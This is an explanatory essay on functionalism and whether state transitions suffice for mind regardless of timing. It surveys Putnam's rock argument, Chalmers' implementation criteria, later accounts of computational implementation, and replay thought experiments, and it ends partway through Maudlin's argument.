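# Functionalism about mind: are state transitions enough, whatever their timing?

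## What does functionalism say a mental state is?

Functionalism is the theory in the philosophy of mind that a mental state, such as a pain, a belief or a wish, is the kind of state it is because of what it does, whatever it is made of. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* illustrates this by comparing diamonds with mousetraps. A diamond has to be carbon with a certain crystal lattice, so another stone just as hard and clear is not a diamond. A mousetrap can be a spring on a board, a box or a patch of glue, so long as it catches mice. Functionalists think mental states are like mousetraps. Aristotle and Hobbes had early forms of the idea, but philosophers worked it out properly only from the 1960s on. According to the encyclopedia, it is still the most widely accepted theory of mental states.

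Pain is the usual example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a simplified version, in which pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce anxiety, the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire to be out of that state and, unless some stronger desire gets in the way, wincing or moaning. Any creature with an internal state that fits this description can be in pain. In humans that state might be the firing of nerve fibres called C-fibres, while in a Martian or an android it might be something different. A system's functional organisation is the whole pattern of causal relations among its inputs, internal states and outputs.

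Some mental states require more than the right organisation inside the head. In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block imagines a cell-for-cell duplicate of a man who remembers his bar mitzvah. The duplicate has the same functional organisation but does not remember a bar mitzvah, because it never had one. Block therefore takes functionalism to cover only "narrow" states, those that do not depend on a person's history or surroundings.

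### Between behaviourism and the brain

Functionalists were reacting to two earlier theories. One of them, logical behaviourism, held that talk about the mind is talk about dispositions to behave, so that "Henry has a toothache" means roughly that Henry is disposed to moan and rub his jaw. But what people do also depends on what else they think and want. Someone who believes it is about to rain may leave their umbrella at home because they like singing in the rain. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined "Super-Spartans", who feel pain but have no disposition to show it. In *An Argument for the Identity Theory* (1966), David Lewis, another of functionalism's founders, added the cases of a perfect actor who pretends for life to have an experience and a total paralytic who has the experience but can never show it.

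*What Is Functionalism?* (Block 2007) explains that functionalists kept behaviourism's link between mental states and behaviour but changed the theory in two places. First, they hold that a mental state is a real inner state that causes behaviour, whereas behaviourists such as Gilbert Ryle denied that mental states cause anything. Second, they define each mental state partly by its relations to other mental states, which is how they deal with Gene.

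The other rival was the identity theory, on which each type of mental state is a type of brain state, in the way that temperature is the average kinetic energy of molecules. Putnam (1975), in *The nature of mental states*, first published in 1967, argued that this would require a single physical-chemical state that mammals, reptiles and octopuses are all in when they are in pain, and that no creature incapable of pain could be in. The same would have to hold for every other psychological state. If hunger in an octopus has a different physical basis from hunger in a mammal, the theory fails. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that some such case exists.

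This is the argument from multiple realizability, the possibility that physically different systems realise the same kind of mental state. Putnam offered it as an empirical bet. He conceded that evolution had separately produced almost identical eyes in octopuses and mammals, and might conceivably have given both the same physical basis for pain. Block strengthens the argument. A difference in material is not enough by itself, since a wooden object and a metal one can share a temperature, but it is hard to think of any physical property that all the possible realisations of a given program share and nothing else has. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports growing resistance to the argument, though it also points out that functionalism could survive without it. If an octopus can be hungry, then the material can vary, but whether the pace can vary too is a separate question.

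### Machine tables, common sense and psychology

Functionalists disagree about how to specify a causal role. Putnam based his account on the finite-state automaton, an abstract machine with a finite list of states and rules for which state follows which, often depending on the input. The passage from one state to the next is a state transition, and a machine table lists all the rules. Putnam let the rules give probabilities instead of certainties. He hypothesised that being capable of pain is having the right kind of functional organisation, which would probably have to include preferences and an ability to learn. A creature with that organisation is in pain when its inputs fall within a particular set, normally signals of bodily damage. Putnam also required that no part of the creature have such an organisation of its own, so that a swarm of bees would not count as a single creature in pain.

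This machine functionalism fits people awkwardly, because a state in the table is the state of the whole system at a moment, whereas a person can be in pain, hungry and worried about money at once. Lewis and the Australian philosopher David Armstrong started instead from the meanings of ordinary mental words. In a 1968 passage quoted in Peter Godfrey-Smith's *Materialism, Then and Now* (2020), Armstrong wrote that "although the mind is not behaviour, it is the cause of behaviour". On this view, we pick out a mental state by what it causes, and scientists then find out which neural state has those effects.

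Lewis's illustration was a bicycle lock. To be unlocked is to be in whatever state typically results from setting the combination and typically lets the lock open at a gentle pull. Someone who takes the lock apart finds that an alignment of slotted discs plays this part, so for that lock, being unlocked is having the slots aligned. Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, put the corresponding argument about minds in three lines:

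- Mental state M = the occupant of causal role R.
- Neural state N = the occupant of causal role R.
- Therefore M = N.

Lewis used a functional definition of pain to argue for an identity theory, on which pain in humans is a brain state and pain in a Martian may be a different physical state. Many functionalists prefer to identify pain with the higher-level property of having some state that fills pain's role, since a human and a Martian in pain share that property.

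Mental states have to be defined together, because each role mentions the others. Lewis did this with a device from the logician Frank Ramsey. Take a theory of the mind, replace every mental word with a variable, and assert that there are states which fit. Block has a toy example. Suppose the whole of psychology were that skin damage causes pain, that pain causes worry and a cry of "ouch", and that worry causes a wrinkled brow. Then, reading ∃ as "there is a state":

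x is in pain if and only if ∃F₁ ∃F₂ (skin damage causes F₁, and F₁ causes both F₂ and "ouch", and F₂ causes brow-wrinkling, and x has F₁).

The right-hand side of the formula contains no mental words. Block objects that anyone could build a simple machine with artificial skin, a brow and a recorded "ouch" that satisfied the formula and felt nothing. Functionalists bet that some much better theory would give a formula that nothing could satisfy without feeling pain.

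Functionalists disagree about which theory should define mental states. Lewis used the platitudes of common sense, which are the things everybody knows about how pains, beliefs and desires are related. Others, including Jerry Fodor, wanted the theory to come from scientific psychology, a view Block named psychofunctionalism. One of Fodor's examples is the decay of a memory trace, a process that psychologists postulate to explain forgetting and that different kinds of tissue might carry out. A common-sense theory may attribute mental states to things with no mind at all, a problem Block calls liberalism. A detailed human psychology has the opposite problem, chauvinism, because it may exclude creatures that have minds but whose states interact a little differently from ours.

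The choice of theory also matters for timing. A machine table of Putnam's kind has no entries for durations, but a Ramsey sentence can include whatever the theory includes, and many theories include times. Lewis explained his method with a detective's reconstruction of a murder, in which Y sets a time bomb in the attic at 11:17 and X meets Z in the billiard room seventeen minutes later. The culprits have to fit those times along with the rest of the story. A theory of memory decay would presumably include the rate at which traces decay. A functionalist can therefore put durations into the role or leave them out.

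### Computation as one kind of organisation

Leaving timing out comes most naturally to computational functionalists, who hold that the organisation that matters for mind is computational. Many discussions treat this view as functionalism itself. Piccinini (2004), in *Functionalism, computationalism, and mental states*, argues that philosophers conflated two doctrines. Functionalism is the view that functional relations make mental states what they are. Computationalism is the hypothesis that those relations are computational. Neither entails the other, and computational functionalism combines the two.

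Putnam, one of the founders of functionalism, saw the problem of timing but set it aside in a couple of sentences. Piccinini's history of the confusion recounts that in 1960 Putnam described an abstract psychology that would specify "the laws controlling the order in which the states succeed one another". In a paper he delivered in 1962, however, he thought it somewhat unlikely that the mind or brain is a Turing machine, partly because he expected that in a human being "time-delays play an important role". He immediately added that a Turing machine could simulate a system with such delays as closely as one liked, so empirical data could not settle whether a brain is a Turing machine or a system with delays. Piccinini notes that Putnam gave no argument for this.

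A functionalist may have other reasons to want more than computation. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Bare Functionalism Versus Digital Computational Functionalism*, notes that two systems may execute exactly the same computations while their concrete inputs and outputs differ. A functionalist may insist that what a robot does in the world, such as throwing water balloons or cooking turkeys, matters as well as what it computes. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, distinguish five levels at which one can describe a system's functions: its behaviour, its computations (the level computational functionalists pick), its intrinsic causal structure, the organism, and the organism together with its environment.

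### A drinks machine

Block's standard example of a machine table describes a machine that sells Coke for ten cents. The machine takes nickels (five cents) and dimes (ten cents) and has two internal states, S1 and S2.

| Coin that goes in | Machine in S1 | Machine in S2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nickel | No output; go to S2 | Emit a Coke; go to S1 |
| Dime | Emit a Coke; stay in S1 | Emit a Coke and a nickel; go to S1 |

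Suppose the machine is in S1 and a customer has two nickels. When the customer inserts the first nickel, the machine gives nothing and goes into S2. When the customer inserts the second, it gives a Coke and returns to S1. If the customer had followed the first nickel with a dime, the machine would have given a Coke and a nickel in change.

Being in S2 consists only in what happens next when a nickel or a dime arrives, though we might label the state "five cents in credit". Gears, a circuit or even something non-physical could realise S2, provided that it stood in the right relations to S1, the coins and the drinks. Block suggests, as a crude picture of machine functionalism, that we think of S1 as the desire for a dime and S2 as the desire for a nickel. Functionalists propose that a human mind has a vastly larger table of the same form, not that a drinks machine desires anything.

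No entry in the table specifies a duration. The machine fits the table whether the customer puts in the second nickel after two seconds or two years, and whether the Coke drops at once or a month later. A machine that went back to S1 by itself after a minute without a new coin would not fit, but that is because it would make a transition the table lacks. To describe that machine, we would have to add an input, such as the ticks of a clock.

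### How much besides order?

If a table like this could describe a mind, going through the right sequence of states still seems too little for a physical system to have that mind. Block (1996), in *What is functionalism?*, considers an automaton that takes a series of 1s and answers "Odd" or "Even" according to how many it has received. If someone shouts "one" at a bucket of water twice, we can label the bucket's physical state S1 at the first shout and S2 at the second, and label the heat it gives off or takes in "Odd" the first time and "Even" the second. Under these labels, the bucket has done exactly what the automaton does. But we chose the labels afterwards, and nothing about the bucket determines what it would have done with a different input. Block concludes that a true realisation has to satisfy the table's conditionals for inputs it never received as well as for those it did.

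That requirement is the counterfactual condition, and it belongs to an account of implementation, the relation between an abstract machine and a physical system that runs it. David Chalmers developed one such account in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), in reply to an argument of Putnam's that would make implementation almost worthless. With the condition in hand, we can separate four claims about what a mind requires:

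1. Order alone suffices: it is enough that the right states occur in the right order.
2. Order suffices if the states are causally linked and the system meets the counterfactual condition. The intervals can be anything at all. This is the order-only view.
3. Relative timing is needed too. The ratios between the durations of the system's processes have to be right, though the whole may run fast or slow.
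4. Timing fitted to the surroundings is needed too. The system has to keep pace with whatever it perceives and acts on.

Different cases distinguish these claims. With enough labelling, the bucket's states can be given the same order as a mind's, but they have none of the causal backing. A brain that stopped for a century between two steps and then resumed could satisfy the order-only view, but its relative timing would be wrong because one interval would be far longer than the others. Slowing every process in the brain by a factor of a million is uniform rescaling, which preserves the ratios between intervals but leaves the brain too slow for a world that has not slowed down. A ball would land long before the brain registered the throw. The need to act before the ball lands is a real-time constraint, a limit in clock time set by what the system interacts with. Even the drinks machine has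 such a constraint if its customer needs to catch a train.

### Thinking and feeling

Each of the four claims can be about cognition or about consciousness. A cognitive system has abilities such as perceiving, remembering and deciding. A conscious system has experience; there is something it is like to be it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a related distinction between intentional states, such as beliefs and desires, which represent the world as being some way, and experiential states, such as pains and sensations of colour, which have a distinctive feel. Some philosophers think functionalism is right about belief and understanding but wrong about sensation. They could accept the order-only view for doing arithmetic and reject it for having a toothache. Chandaria and colleagues also treat consciousness and intelligence as independent in principle, although they find that the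 features that suggest consciousness overlap heavily with those that intelligence needs.

Lewis argues in *Mad Pain and Martian Pain* that pain is a feeling, and that for a state to be pain and for it to feel painful are the same thing. A theory of what makes a state pain is therefore also a theory of how it feels. This will not persuade anyone who doubts that a causal role could make a state pain, as Lewis more or less grants. But if Lewis is right, it rules out a popular halfway position, which accepts that a creature slowed a million times is in pain but leaves open whether it feels anything.

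## Does every rock run every program?

In an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, Putnam argued against the computational functionalism he had helped to found. He set out to prove that every ordinary open system, such as a rock, realises every finite-state automaton. If realising the right automaton is enough for having a mind, then a rock has a mind. Putnam took this to show that computation cannot be the foundation of a theory of mind. Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, points out that the result would also undermine much of cognitive science. Cognitive scientists explain how people recognise faces or add up by describing particular computations in the brain, and those descriptions explain nothing if the brain, like everything else, carries out every computation.

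### Putnam's rock

An open system is one that its surroundings can affect. Light and gravity reach the rock from outside, and some of their sources act as natural clocks, so Putnam assumed that the rock is never in the same total physical state twice. Chalmers granted this assumption in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*

Putnam's example is an automaton with two states, A and B, and no inputs or outputs. A always leads to B, and B always leads back to A. He wanted to show that the rock runs this automaton from 12:00 to 12:07, going through the sequence ABABABA. The construction has four steps:

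1. Cut the seven minutes into seven one-minute stages, beginning at 12:00, 12:01 and so on up to 12:06.
2. For each stage, collect all the total physical states that the rock passes through in that minute. Call these collections s₁ to s₇. Since no total state ever recurs, no two collections overlap.
3. Say that the rock is in state a whenever it is in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and in state b whenever it is in s₂, s₄ or s₆.
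4. Pair a with A, and b with B.

During those seven minutes the rock goes through abababa, as the automaton's table requires. Putnam argued that these transitions are also causal, because someone who knew the rock's total state at one moment, the laws of nature and everything that would strike the rock afterwards could work out that the rock would pass from a to b. The same method works for any other automaton without input. We list the states the automaton would go through, in order, and group the rock's stages to match.

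Many people first object that a and b are not real states, only lists that Putnam drew up to suit his argument. Chalmers does not rely on this objection, because he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that would support it. Sprevak points out that many accepted physical states are also groupings of this kind, including the states of an ordinary computer, which may consist of various electrical signals in various components. Chalmers also rejects the complaint that Putnam's states change with time. The times of day only pick out certain physical conditions. Once those conditions are listed, the rock would be in state a whenever it met one of them, whatever the time.

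### Walls and pails

John Searle, a long-standing critic of the idea that minds are programs, similarly claimed that, under the right interpretation, the wall of his room was running the WordStar word processor. In Sprevak's version of the argument, a brick wall behind a computer contains more than 10²⁵ moving atoms, so some pattern in the wall almost certainly has the same structure as the electrical activity in the computer. Searle concluded that observers attribute computation to things and that it is not a physical feature of anything. But he did not show that the pattern exists, whereas Putnam gave a method for finding it.

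William Lycan reports an older case from the Australian philosopher Ian Hinckfuss. A pail of spring water in the sun is full of convection currents and breeding bacteria, with even more activity among the molecules. For a brief period, all this activity might by chance have the functional organisation of a human being. Would the pail then have thoughts? Putnam's argument doesn't need such a coincidence or so much activity, since it requires only that his rock never repeat a state. *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered* lists a dozen authors who have responded to arguments of this general kind, from Fodor in 1981 to Piccinini in 2015.

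### What the rock would have done

Like Block's bucket of water, Putnam's rock fails the counterfactual condition, and according to Chalmers it does so in two ways.

The transitions the rock did make were not reliable. If one more photon had struck it, or the sun had been a centimetre further away, the rock would have gone into physical states that are not on Putnam's list. Putnam's imaginary calculator can predict the passage from a to b only because it has advance information about what will hit the rock during the next minute, which makes the prediction easy. If the rock is running a program, its state in one minute should itself lead to its state in the next.

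The rock also has nothing that corresponds to the transitions the automaton did not make, so Putnam has matched only one run of the machine. Suppose the automaton has further states C, D and E, with rules that C leads to D and D to E. On this run the machine never enters C, so Putnam's recipe does not tell us which physical states of the rock count as C, let alone ensure that they would lead to D.

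Putnam had expected such a reply, and objected that claims about what would have happened depend on which possible worlds are most similar to ours, and that this similarity is hopelessly vague. Chalmers answers that his condition does not rely on similarity. It requires that whenever the system is in a, however it got there, it goes on to b. We expect the same generality of any law, and would not call gravity a law if it held only between 12:00 and 12:07 today.

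This answer raises a problem. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a survey of objections to machine consciousness, reports Colin Klein's worry that computation depends on what could have happened, while consciousness presumably depends only on what does happen. The next section discusses an imaginary machine that Tim Maudlin designed to press this point.

### A clock and a dial

For some years most philosophers in the debate, including Chalmers, thought that the counterfactual condition refuted the argument that every rock runs every program. In 1996 Chalmers showed that it did not.

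He asks us to add two simple parts to the system. A clock is a part that reliably goes through a long series of different states, whatever happens around it, so an oscillator that keeps returning to the same few states doesn't count. A dial is a part with many possible positions that stays in whichever one it starts in. We can write the state of the whole as [i, j], where i is the clock's reading and j is the dial's position.

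Our automaton alternates between A and B, as before, and would alternate between C and D if it ever started in one of them. The dial is in fact at position 1. We pair [1, 1] with A, [2, 1] with B, [3, 1] with A, and so on. We also pair [1, 2] with C, [2, 2] with D, [3, 2] with C, and so on. If the dial had been at position 2, the system would have gone through CDCD, as the table requires. Both sets of transitions are reliable because the clock is reliable. The only remaining problem is that a clock with finitely many readings eventually runs out, so Chalmers supposes that it never does.

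A system with a clock and a dial therefore meets the counterfactual condition for every automaton that has no input. Sprevak notes that a wristwatch placed inside the object could supply the clock, and Chalmers suggests that marks on a rock would serve as a dial.

Chalmers accepts the result but attributes it to the simplicity of automata without input. Such an automaton can only follow a fixed sequence of states from each starting state until it enters a loop, and even a watch has that much structure. A wind-up toy or a videotape of someone's life could follow the same sequence as the person without being a cognitive system, because a cognitive system must at least be able to follow a different one.

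### Would fixed durations keep the rock out?

Neither the automaton's table nor the counterfactual condition includes any durations, and it is tempting to think that this is how the rock gets in. Suppose, then, that the table does include them. The machine has to stay in A for 30 seconds and in B for 100 seconds. Putnam's stages do not have to be equal, so we can move the boundaries to fit:

| Stage | Original boundaries | Boundaries for the new schedule | State |
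|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | 12:00–12:01 | 12:00:00–12:00:30 | A |
| s₂ | 12:01–12:02 | 12:00:30–12:02:10 | B |
| s₃ | 12:02–12:03 | 12:02:10–12:02:40 | A |
| s₄ | 12:03–12:04 | 12:02:40–12:04:20 | B |
| s₅ | 12:04–12:05 | 12:04:20–12:04:50 | A |
| s₆ | 12:05–12:06 | 12:04:50–12:06:30 | B |
| s₇ | 12:06–12:07 | 12:06:30–12:07:00 | A |

The construction requires only that no total physical state recurs, which holds however we divide the seven minutes. *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test* (2013) states Putnam's theorem for every interval of real time divisible into as many parts as the automaton has steps. The parts can be any length.

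A rock with a clock and a dial can also meet requirements on how long each state lasts. If the clock's reading changes every ten seconds, we can assign three successive readings to A, so that A lasts 30 seconds, the next ten to B, so that B lasts 100 seconds, and so on. The system would then keep to this schedule whatever happened around it. Duration requirements do rule out a rock whose clock is too coarse, such as one that changes once an hour, but not a rock whose clock is fine enough.

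The rock example therefore doesn't support the view that relative timing matters to the mind. Anyone who holds the order-only view, however, has to explain why the rock doesn't run every program without appealing to timing.

### Inputs, and a box that remembers them

An automaton with inputs can branch, as the drinks machine does depending on whether it gets a nickel or a dime. Putnam conceded that a rock does not realise every automaton of this kind, because the rock would need suitable inputs and outputs. This assumes that we cannot choose the inputs and outputs as freely as he chose the inner states. A word processor, for example, has to respond to actual keystrokes and produce actual text. Sprevak observes that the concession would make almost no difference if any effect on a wall's surface could count as a keystroke.

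Putnam did claim, however, that any system with a given pattern of inputs and outputs realises every automaton with that pattern, whatever goes on inside the system. If so, functionalism makes having a mind only a matter of behaving in the right way, and Putnam concluded that "'functionalism', if it were correct, would imply behaviorism!"

Chalmers illustrates the problem with this by comparing two machines. One outputs zero whatever the input. The other takes a number and calculates exhaustively whether it is prime, but outputs zero at every step and again at the end, whatever the result. We could never tell them apart from outside, but surely most devices that always output zero are not testing for primes.

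Chalmers also finds a way to meet the counterfactual condition, so that condition does not separate them. Putnam's inner states follow one another as time passes, and nothing in his construction would make them differ if the input were different. Chalmers therefore gives the zero machine a dial and an input memory, a part that enters a different state for every possible series of inputs. The memory could be a tape that records everything received, with a blank entry for each step at which nothing arrives.

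After a given series of inputs, the prime-tester would be in a particular state, perhaps partway through finding that 7 divides 91. We pair the tape that records this series with that state, and do the same for every other possible tape. Each series leaves a different tape, so no tape is paired with two conflicting states. If the input had been 97, the tape would have been different, and we would have paired it with the state the prime-tester would have reached. The outputs agree because they are all zero. We use the dial for any states the machine could not reach from its actual starting point, which completely satisfies the counterfactual condition. By this definition, the box implements the prime-tester even though it has never divided anything. Chalmers finds this quite counterintuitive but thinks we have to accept it.

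By the same trick, two people who would behave alike in all circumstances would realise the same automata, provided that each carried a dial and a video camera to record inputs. A functionalism that required only realising the right automaton would therefore not be much of an improvement on behaviourism.

Block's lookup table also counts as an implementation in this way. In 1981 Block described a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible series of remarks and holds a conversation by looking up what to say next. He meant it as a counterexample to behaviourism, since the machine would talk intelligently without having any intelligence. The table is a tree in which each position corresponds to one series of inputs, so it works as an input memory. An infinite table would realise every automaton with the same behaviour, including any automaton that is supposed to be sufficient for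 a mind. A real table would be finite, so one might object that its transitions fail where the table ends. Chalmers asks whether the same objection applies to human beings, whose lifetimes are also finite.

Requiring durations to match would not rule out these false implementations either. If the tape also records when each input arrived, and the system has a clock, then every moment of every possible history has its own physical state. We can pair each of these with whatever state the prime-tester would be in at that moment. The only times we cannot choose are those of the outputs, because outputs are events in the outside world, which is why relabeling a rock's states cannot make it land a plane.

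### States with parts

Chalmers thinks the trouble lies in treating each state of a machine as a single item with no inner structure. The prime-tester's state, for example, has one part that holds the number under test, another that holds the current divisor, and so on. He therefore replaces finite-state automata with combinatorial-state automata. A state of such an automaton is a list of substates, [S¹, S², …, Sⁿ], and a rule for each place on the list determines its next value from the present values and the inputs. A physical system implements the automaton if we can divide it into parts, one for each place on the list, so that each part would change in the right way for every combination of values and inputs. Chalmers also requires the parts to occupy separate regions of space.

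This excludes the zero machine with its tape. If we changed the divisor in a real prime-tester from 7 to 11 and left everything else alone, it would then divide by 11. The tape contains no divisor that we could change separately.

Chalmers considers giving each part of a three-part machine its own tape. Recording only the part's own past and the inputs isn't enough, because what a part should do next usually depends on the other two. Each part therefore has to copy the records of all three at every step, which triples the length of the records each time. After 100 steps they are 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, times their original length. The machine would soon be larger than the known universe. An automaton that could plausibly have a mind would have far more than three parts, and a tape-based imitation of it would reach the limits of the universe within a fraction of a second of brain activity.

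Chalmers concludes that no physically possible system implements a complex combinatorial-state automaton by trickery. He grants that a system too large to be physically possible might, and he considers this a blemish on his definition. To remove it, he suggests requiring a single uniform mechanism behind each transition, or requiring the recorded states to make a causal difference to what the system does, but does not work out either suggestion.

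The new automata also help with the case of a person who is blind, deaf and completely paralysed, and so has almost no inputs or outputs but can still think. If only the lack of inputs and outputs ruled out the rock, it would rule out this person too. Chalmers could reply that the inputs begin further in, at the optic nerve or the visual cortex. Combinatorial states make that reply unnecessary, since a brain cut off from the world still has billions of parts, each of which would respond if others were different.

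Different observers can still truthfully describe one object as implementing different automata. Everything implements the automaton with a single state, and a computer can run several programs at once. Chalmers sees no harm in this, because whether each description fits is a matter of fact. His definition specifies which parts must change and in response to what, but not how long any change takes. So it is a detailed version of the order-only view, and it excludes the rock. Chalmers admits that the mind may depend on continuous processes that no automaton with discrete states can capture.

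### Objections to Chalmers

Sprevak doubts that Chalmers can extend his definition, as he hoped, to every other kind of computing device by first describing the device as a combinatorial-state automaton. A Turing machine, for example, keeps its data on a tape, separate from the mechanism that works on them, and it has to pass every square in between to get from square 1 to square 15,000. In the translated description, tape and mechanism are entries on the same list, and any entry can depend directly on any other. The translation can also lose information about which operations happen at the same time. Some models in cognitive science fit even less well, such as MOSAIC, a model of how people control their movements. It has no common clock, its output depends continuously on its input, and differential equations describe it best. Sprevak accepts that one brain could satisfy both such a description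 and a combinatorial-state one, but he denies that the two would have the same content.

Sprevak also argues that a rock can still count as running every program despite this defence. The defence depends on the parts being independent, since otherwise we could code the list of substates as a single number and return to Putnam's simple automata. But separate regions of space are the wrong test of independence. Radio signals of different frequencies can carry separate data through the same space, and the mercury delay lines in early computers stored data as pulses that travelled through the same tube, distinguished only by their timing. Rocks also have separate regions. Sprevak picks several adjoining regions of an open system, applies Putnam's construction to each, and treats what happens at their borders as the inputs and outputs that pass between them. The whole system then goes through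 the right lists of substates.

That is enough to show that Chalmers needs a better account of independence. It is less clear that it revives the claim that a rock runs every program. Sprevak says that it would not be hard to make these transitions hold counterfactually as well, but he does not show how, and this is the step that made the tapes larger than the universe. He proposes defining independence by what the parts represent. He also worries about pairing physical states with abstract ones, which seems to require that abstract mathematical objects exist.

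Matthias Scheutz objected in 2001 that Chalmers was wrong to require the causal structure of a system to have the same form as the automaton. He proposed using bisimulation instead, a relation from computer science in which each of two systems can match every transition of the other, even if one has more states. This excludes unwanted implementations in a way that suits computing practice. But it means that two systems can be equivalent as computations even when one is causally much simpler, so a functionalist has to decide which kind of equivalence matters for the mind.

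Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Triviality arguments against functionalism*, gives a new argument of Putnam's type that needs less than Chalmers's input memory. He thinks functionalists can resist such arguments, but only by restricting which physical states can together realise one functional state. On his view, anything could play the functional role without this restriction. Accepting it would mean giving up some of the independence from physics that functionalists usually claim for functional descriptions.

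### Later accounts of implementation

Most later accounts accept some restriction of this sort but differ over where it comes from. For Piccinini, it comes from the mechanism. As Ma and Kanai (2026) summarise his view in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, a computing system is a mechanism whose function is to process certain items according to rules that do not depend on the material. On this view, the names "0" and "1" are arbitrary, but which voltages count as the same digit is not, because the mechanism responds to some voltages in the same way and to others differently. This excludes Putnam's rock, because nothing in it responds to s₁ and s₃ in one way and to s₂ in another. It also distinguishes the lookup table from a thinking system with the same behaviour, because their mechanisms differ.

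Neal Anderson and Piccinini developed a "robust mapping" account in their 2024 book *The Physical Signature of Computation*. They still pair physical states with computational states, but they require the physical states to carry exactly as much information about the computation as the computational states do. Putnam's rock carries too much, because if we know that it is in s₃, we know that it has made exactly two transitions, whereas if we know only that the automaton is in A, we don't know how many it has made. The zero machine's tape also carries too much, because it preserves the entire history of the inputs, which the prime-tester's state does not.

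In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) propose that a system implements an algorithm if interfering with the system has the same results, after translation, as interfering with the algorithm. Their main example is a task in which someone sees two pairs of shapes and has to say whether both pairs match or both differ. An obvious algorithm compares the shapes in each pair and then compares the two answers. In earlier work, Geiger and colleagues had trained an artificial neural network on this task and looked for that algorithm inside it. They could not find it by assigning groups of the network's units to the steps of the algorithm, but they did find it after a rotation, a mathematical operation that treats certain mixtures of the units' activity as the variables. So some translation is necessary, but if every translation is allowed,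 every neural network implements every algorithm, which is the same problem as every rock running every program. Geiger and colleagues think that which translations to allow should depend on what we want computational explanations to do, especially on how well they predict behaviour in new cases.

Ma and Kanai want something firmer, because they are concerned with consciousness, and whether someone is conscious cannot depend on what other people find explanatory. They defend intrinsic computational functionalism, on which only the computations a system performs in virtue of its own organisation can matter for consciousness. They set two conditions:

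- The property has to survive relabelling. One series of voltages can stand for Beethoven's Fifth or for stock-market prices, depending on who reads it, so neither reading counts. A triangle's angles, by contrast, stay the same if we swap the names of the axes.
- The system's variables have to constrain one another, and this has to show in how the system responds when someone interferes with them.

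The second condition excludes lookup tables, recordings, and bimetallic strips, which are metal strips that bend as they warm up. A bimetallic strip responds reliably to interference, but at the level of description Ma and Kanai consider, it has only one variable, so there is nothing for that variable to constrain. A small Hopfield network, a set of simple connected units that settles into stored patterns, meets both conditions. Ma and Kanai do not think this makes it conscious, since the conditions are necessary but not sufficient.

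*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) illustrates the idea with a system of two variables, x and y, each 0 or 1. At every step the system outputs x. The next x is the present y, and the next y is 1 if exactly one of x and the input is 1. Starting from x = 0 and y = 0, with inputs 1, 0 and 0, the outputs are 0, 0, 1, 0. If we force y to 0 just after the first input, the later 1 disappears. A lookup table that stores the right output for every series of inputs would behave identically from outside, but it has no y to force. Kanai and Ma had earlier defined a system's states only by its future inputs and outputs. They found, as Chalmers had with his simpler automata, that a lookup table then counted as the same system as the one it imitated, so they now include the effects of interfering with a system's internal variables.

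Ma and Kanai reply to Putnam that when a fanciful code maps a rock's states onto a mind's, nothing in the rock responds to such interference as the mind's variables would. This seems right, but an observer still has to decide where the system ends, which variables describe it and which kinds of interference count. Ma and Kanai admit this, but argue that such choices, unlike labels, can turn out to be wrong, because they lead to predictions that experiments may refute.

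*From Maps to Metabolism*, another paper of 2026, shows how far the debate has moved from Putnam's rock. It attacks computationalism, yet accepts Kanai's claim that a system's causal organisation is real and independent of observers. It argues that consciousness also requires a living body that produces and maintains itself and so has a stake in its own future. A machine could have the same causal organisation without such a body.

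Kanai and Ma work out their mathematics only for systems that change in discrete steps, and leave open how to extend it to continuous time. Their definitions treat time as a count of steps, so a slow system can realise the same structure as a fast one. Yet when they discuss Block's thought experiment, in which the people of China act out the workings of a brain, they suggest that such systems may lack, among other things, the brain's "temporal density". Their definitions can't express this difference because they only count steps.

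## Could two systems make the same state transitions and differ in mind?

If a mind requires only the right state transitions, two systems that make the same transitions cannot differ mentally. Critics of functionalism have therefore looked for counterexamples. In some of these, two systems match in nearly every physical event, down to the millisecond, yet seem to differ in whether anyone is thinking or in pain.

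### A brain and its replay

Suppose surgeons cut every connection between the neurons of a living brain, then fit each neuron with a small device that makes it fire exactly when its neighbours would have made it fire. The philosopher Arnold Zuboff told a story like this, with devices he called "impulse cartridges". Maudlin (1989) explains in *Computation and Consciousness* why it does not threaten the view that the mind is a program. All the neurons fire in the same order and at the same moments as before. But in the intact brain, neuron B would have stayed silent if neuron A had, whereas now B fires whatever A does. The brain is only replaying a fixed pattern of firing, so it no longer runs the program.

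Maudlin thinks the replay doesn't even repeat the brain's pattern of activity. If we swapped two neurons in a working brain, each would take over the other's causal role. The pattern would be the same as before if each neuron now fired when the other used to. So a neuron's place in the pattern depends on its causal role, and in the replay no neuron has one.

Most functionalists would deny that the replay thinks, because none of its states produces the next. Kanai and Ma rule out a film of a brain for the same reason. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* mentions an even simpler case, an algorithm written out along a wall, where the states are in the right order from left to right but nothing happens.

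The replay refutes the claim that going through the right states in the right order is enough. It also refutes the claim that the right order and timing are enough together, because its timing is perfect. The order-only view survives because it also requires causal links and counterfactual backing, and the replay has neither. Since it lacks both, the replay can't show which of them matters. Maudlin designed a machine that has one without much of the other.

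### The laziest machine that could have a toothache

Maudlin's argument is about consciousness. He claims that the following three statements cannot all be true:

1. **Sufficiency.** For some program, any machine that runs it on certain data has a particular experience, such as a toothache, while it runs.
2. **Necessity.** Nothing has that experience unless it is performing some nontrivial computation.
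3. **Supervenience.** If two systems engage in exactly the same physical activity over a period, they have the same experiences during that period, if they have any.

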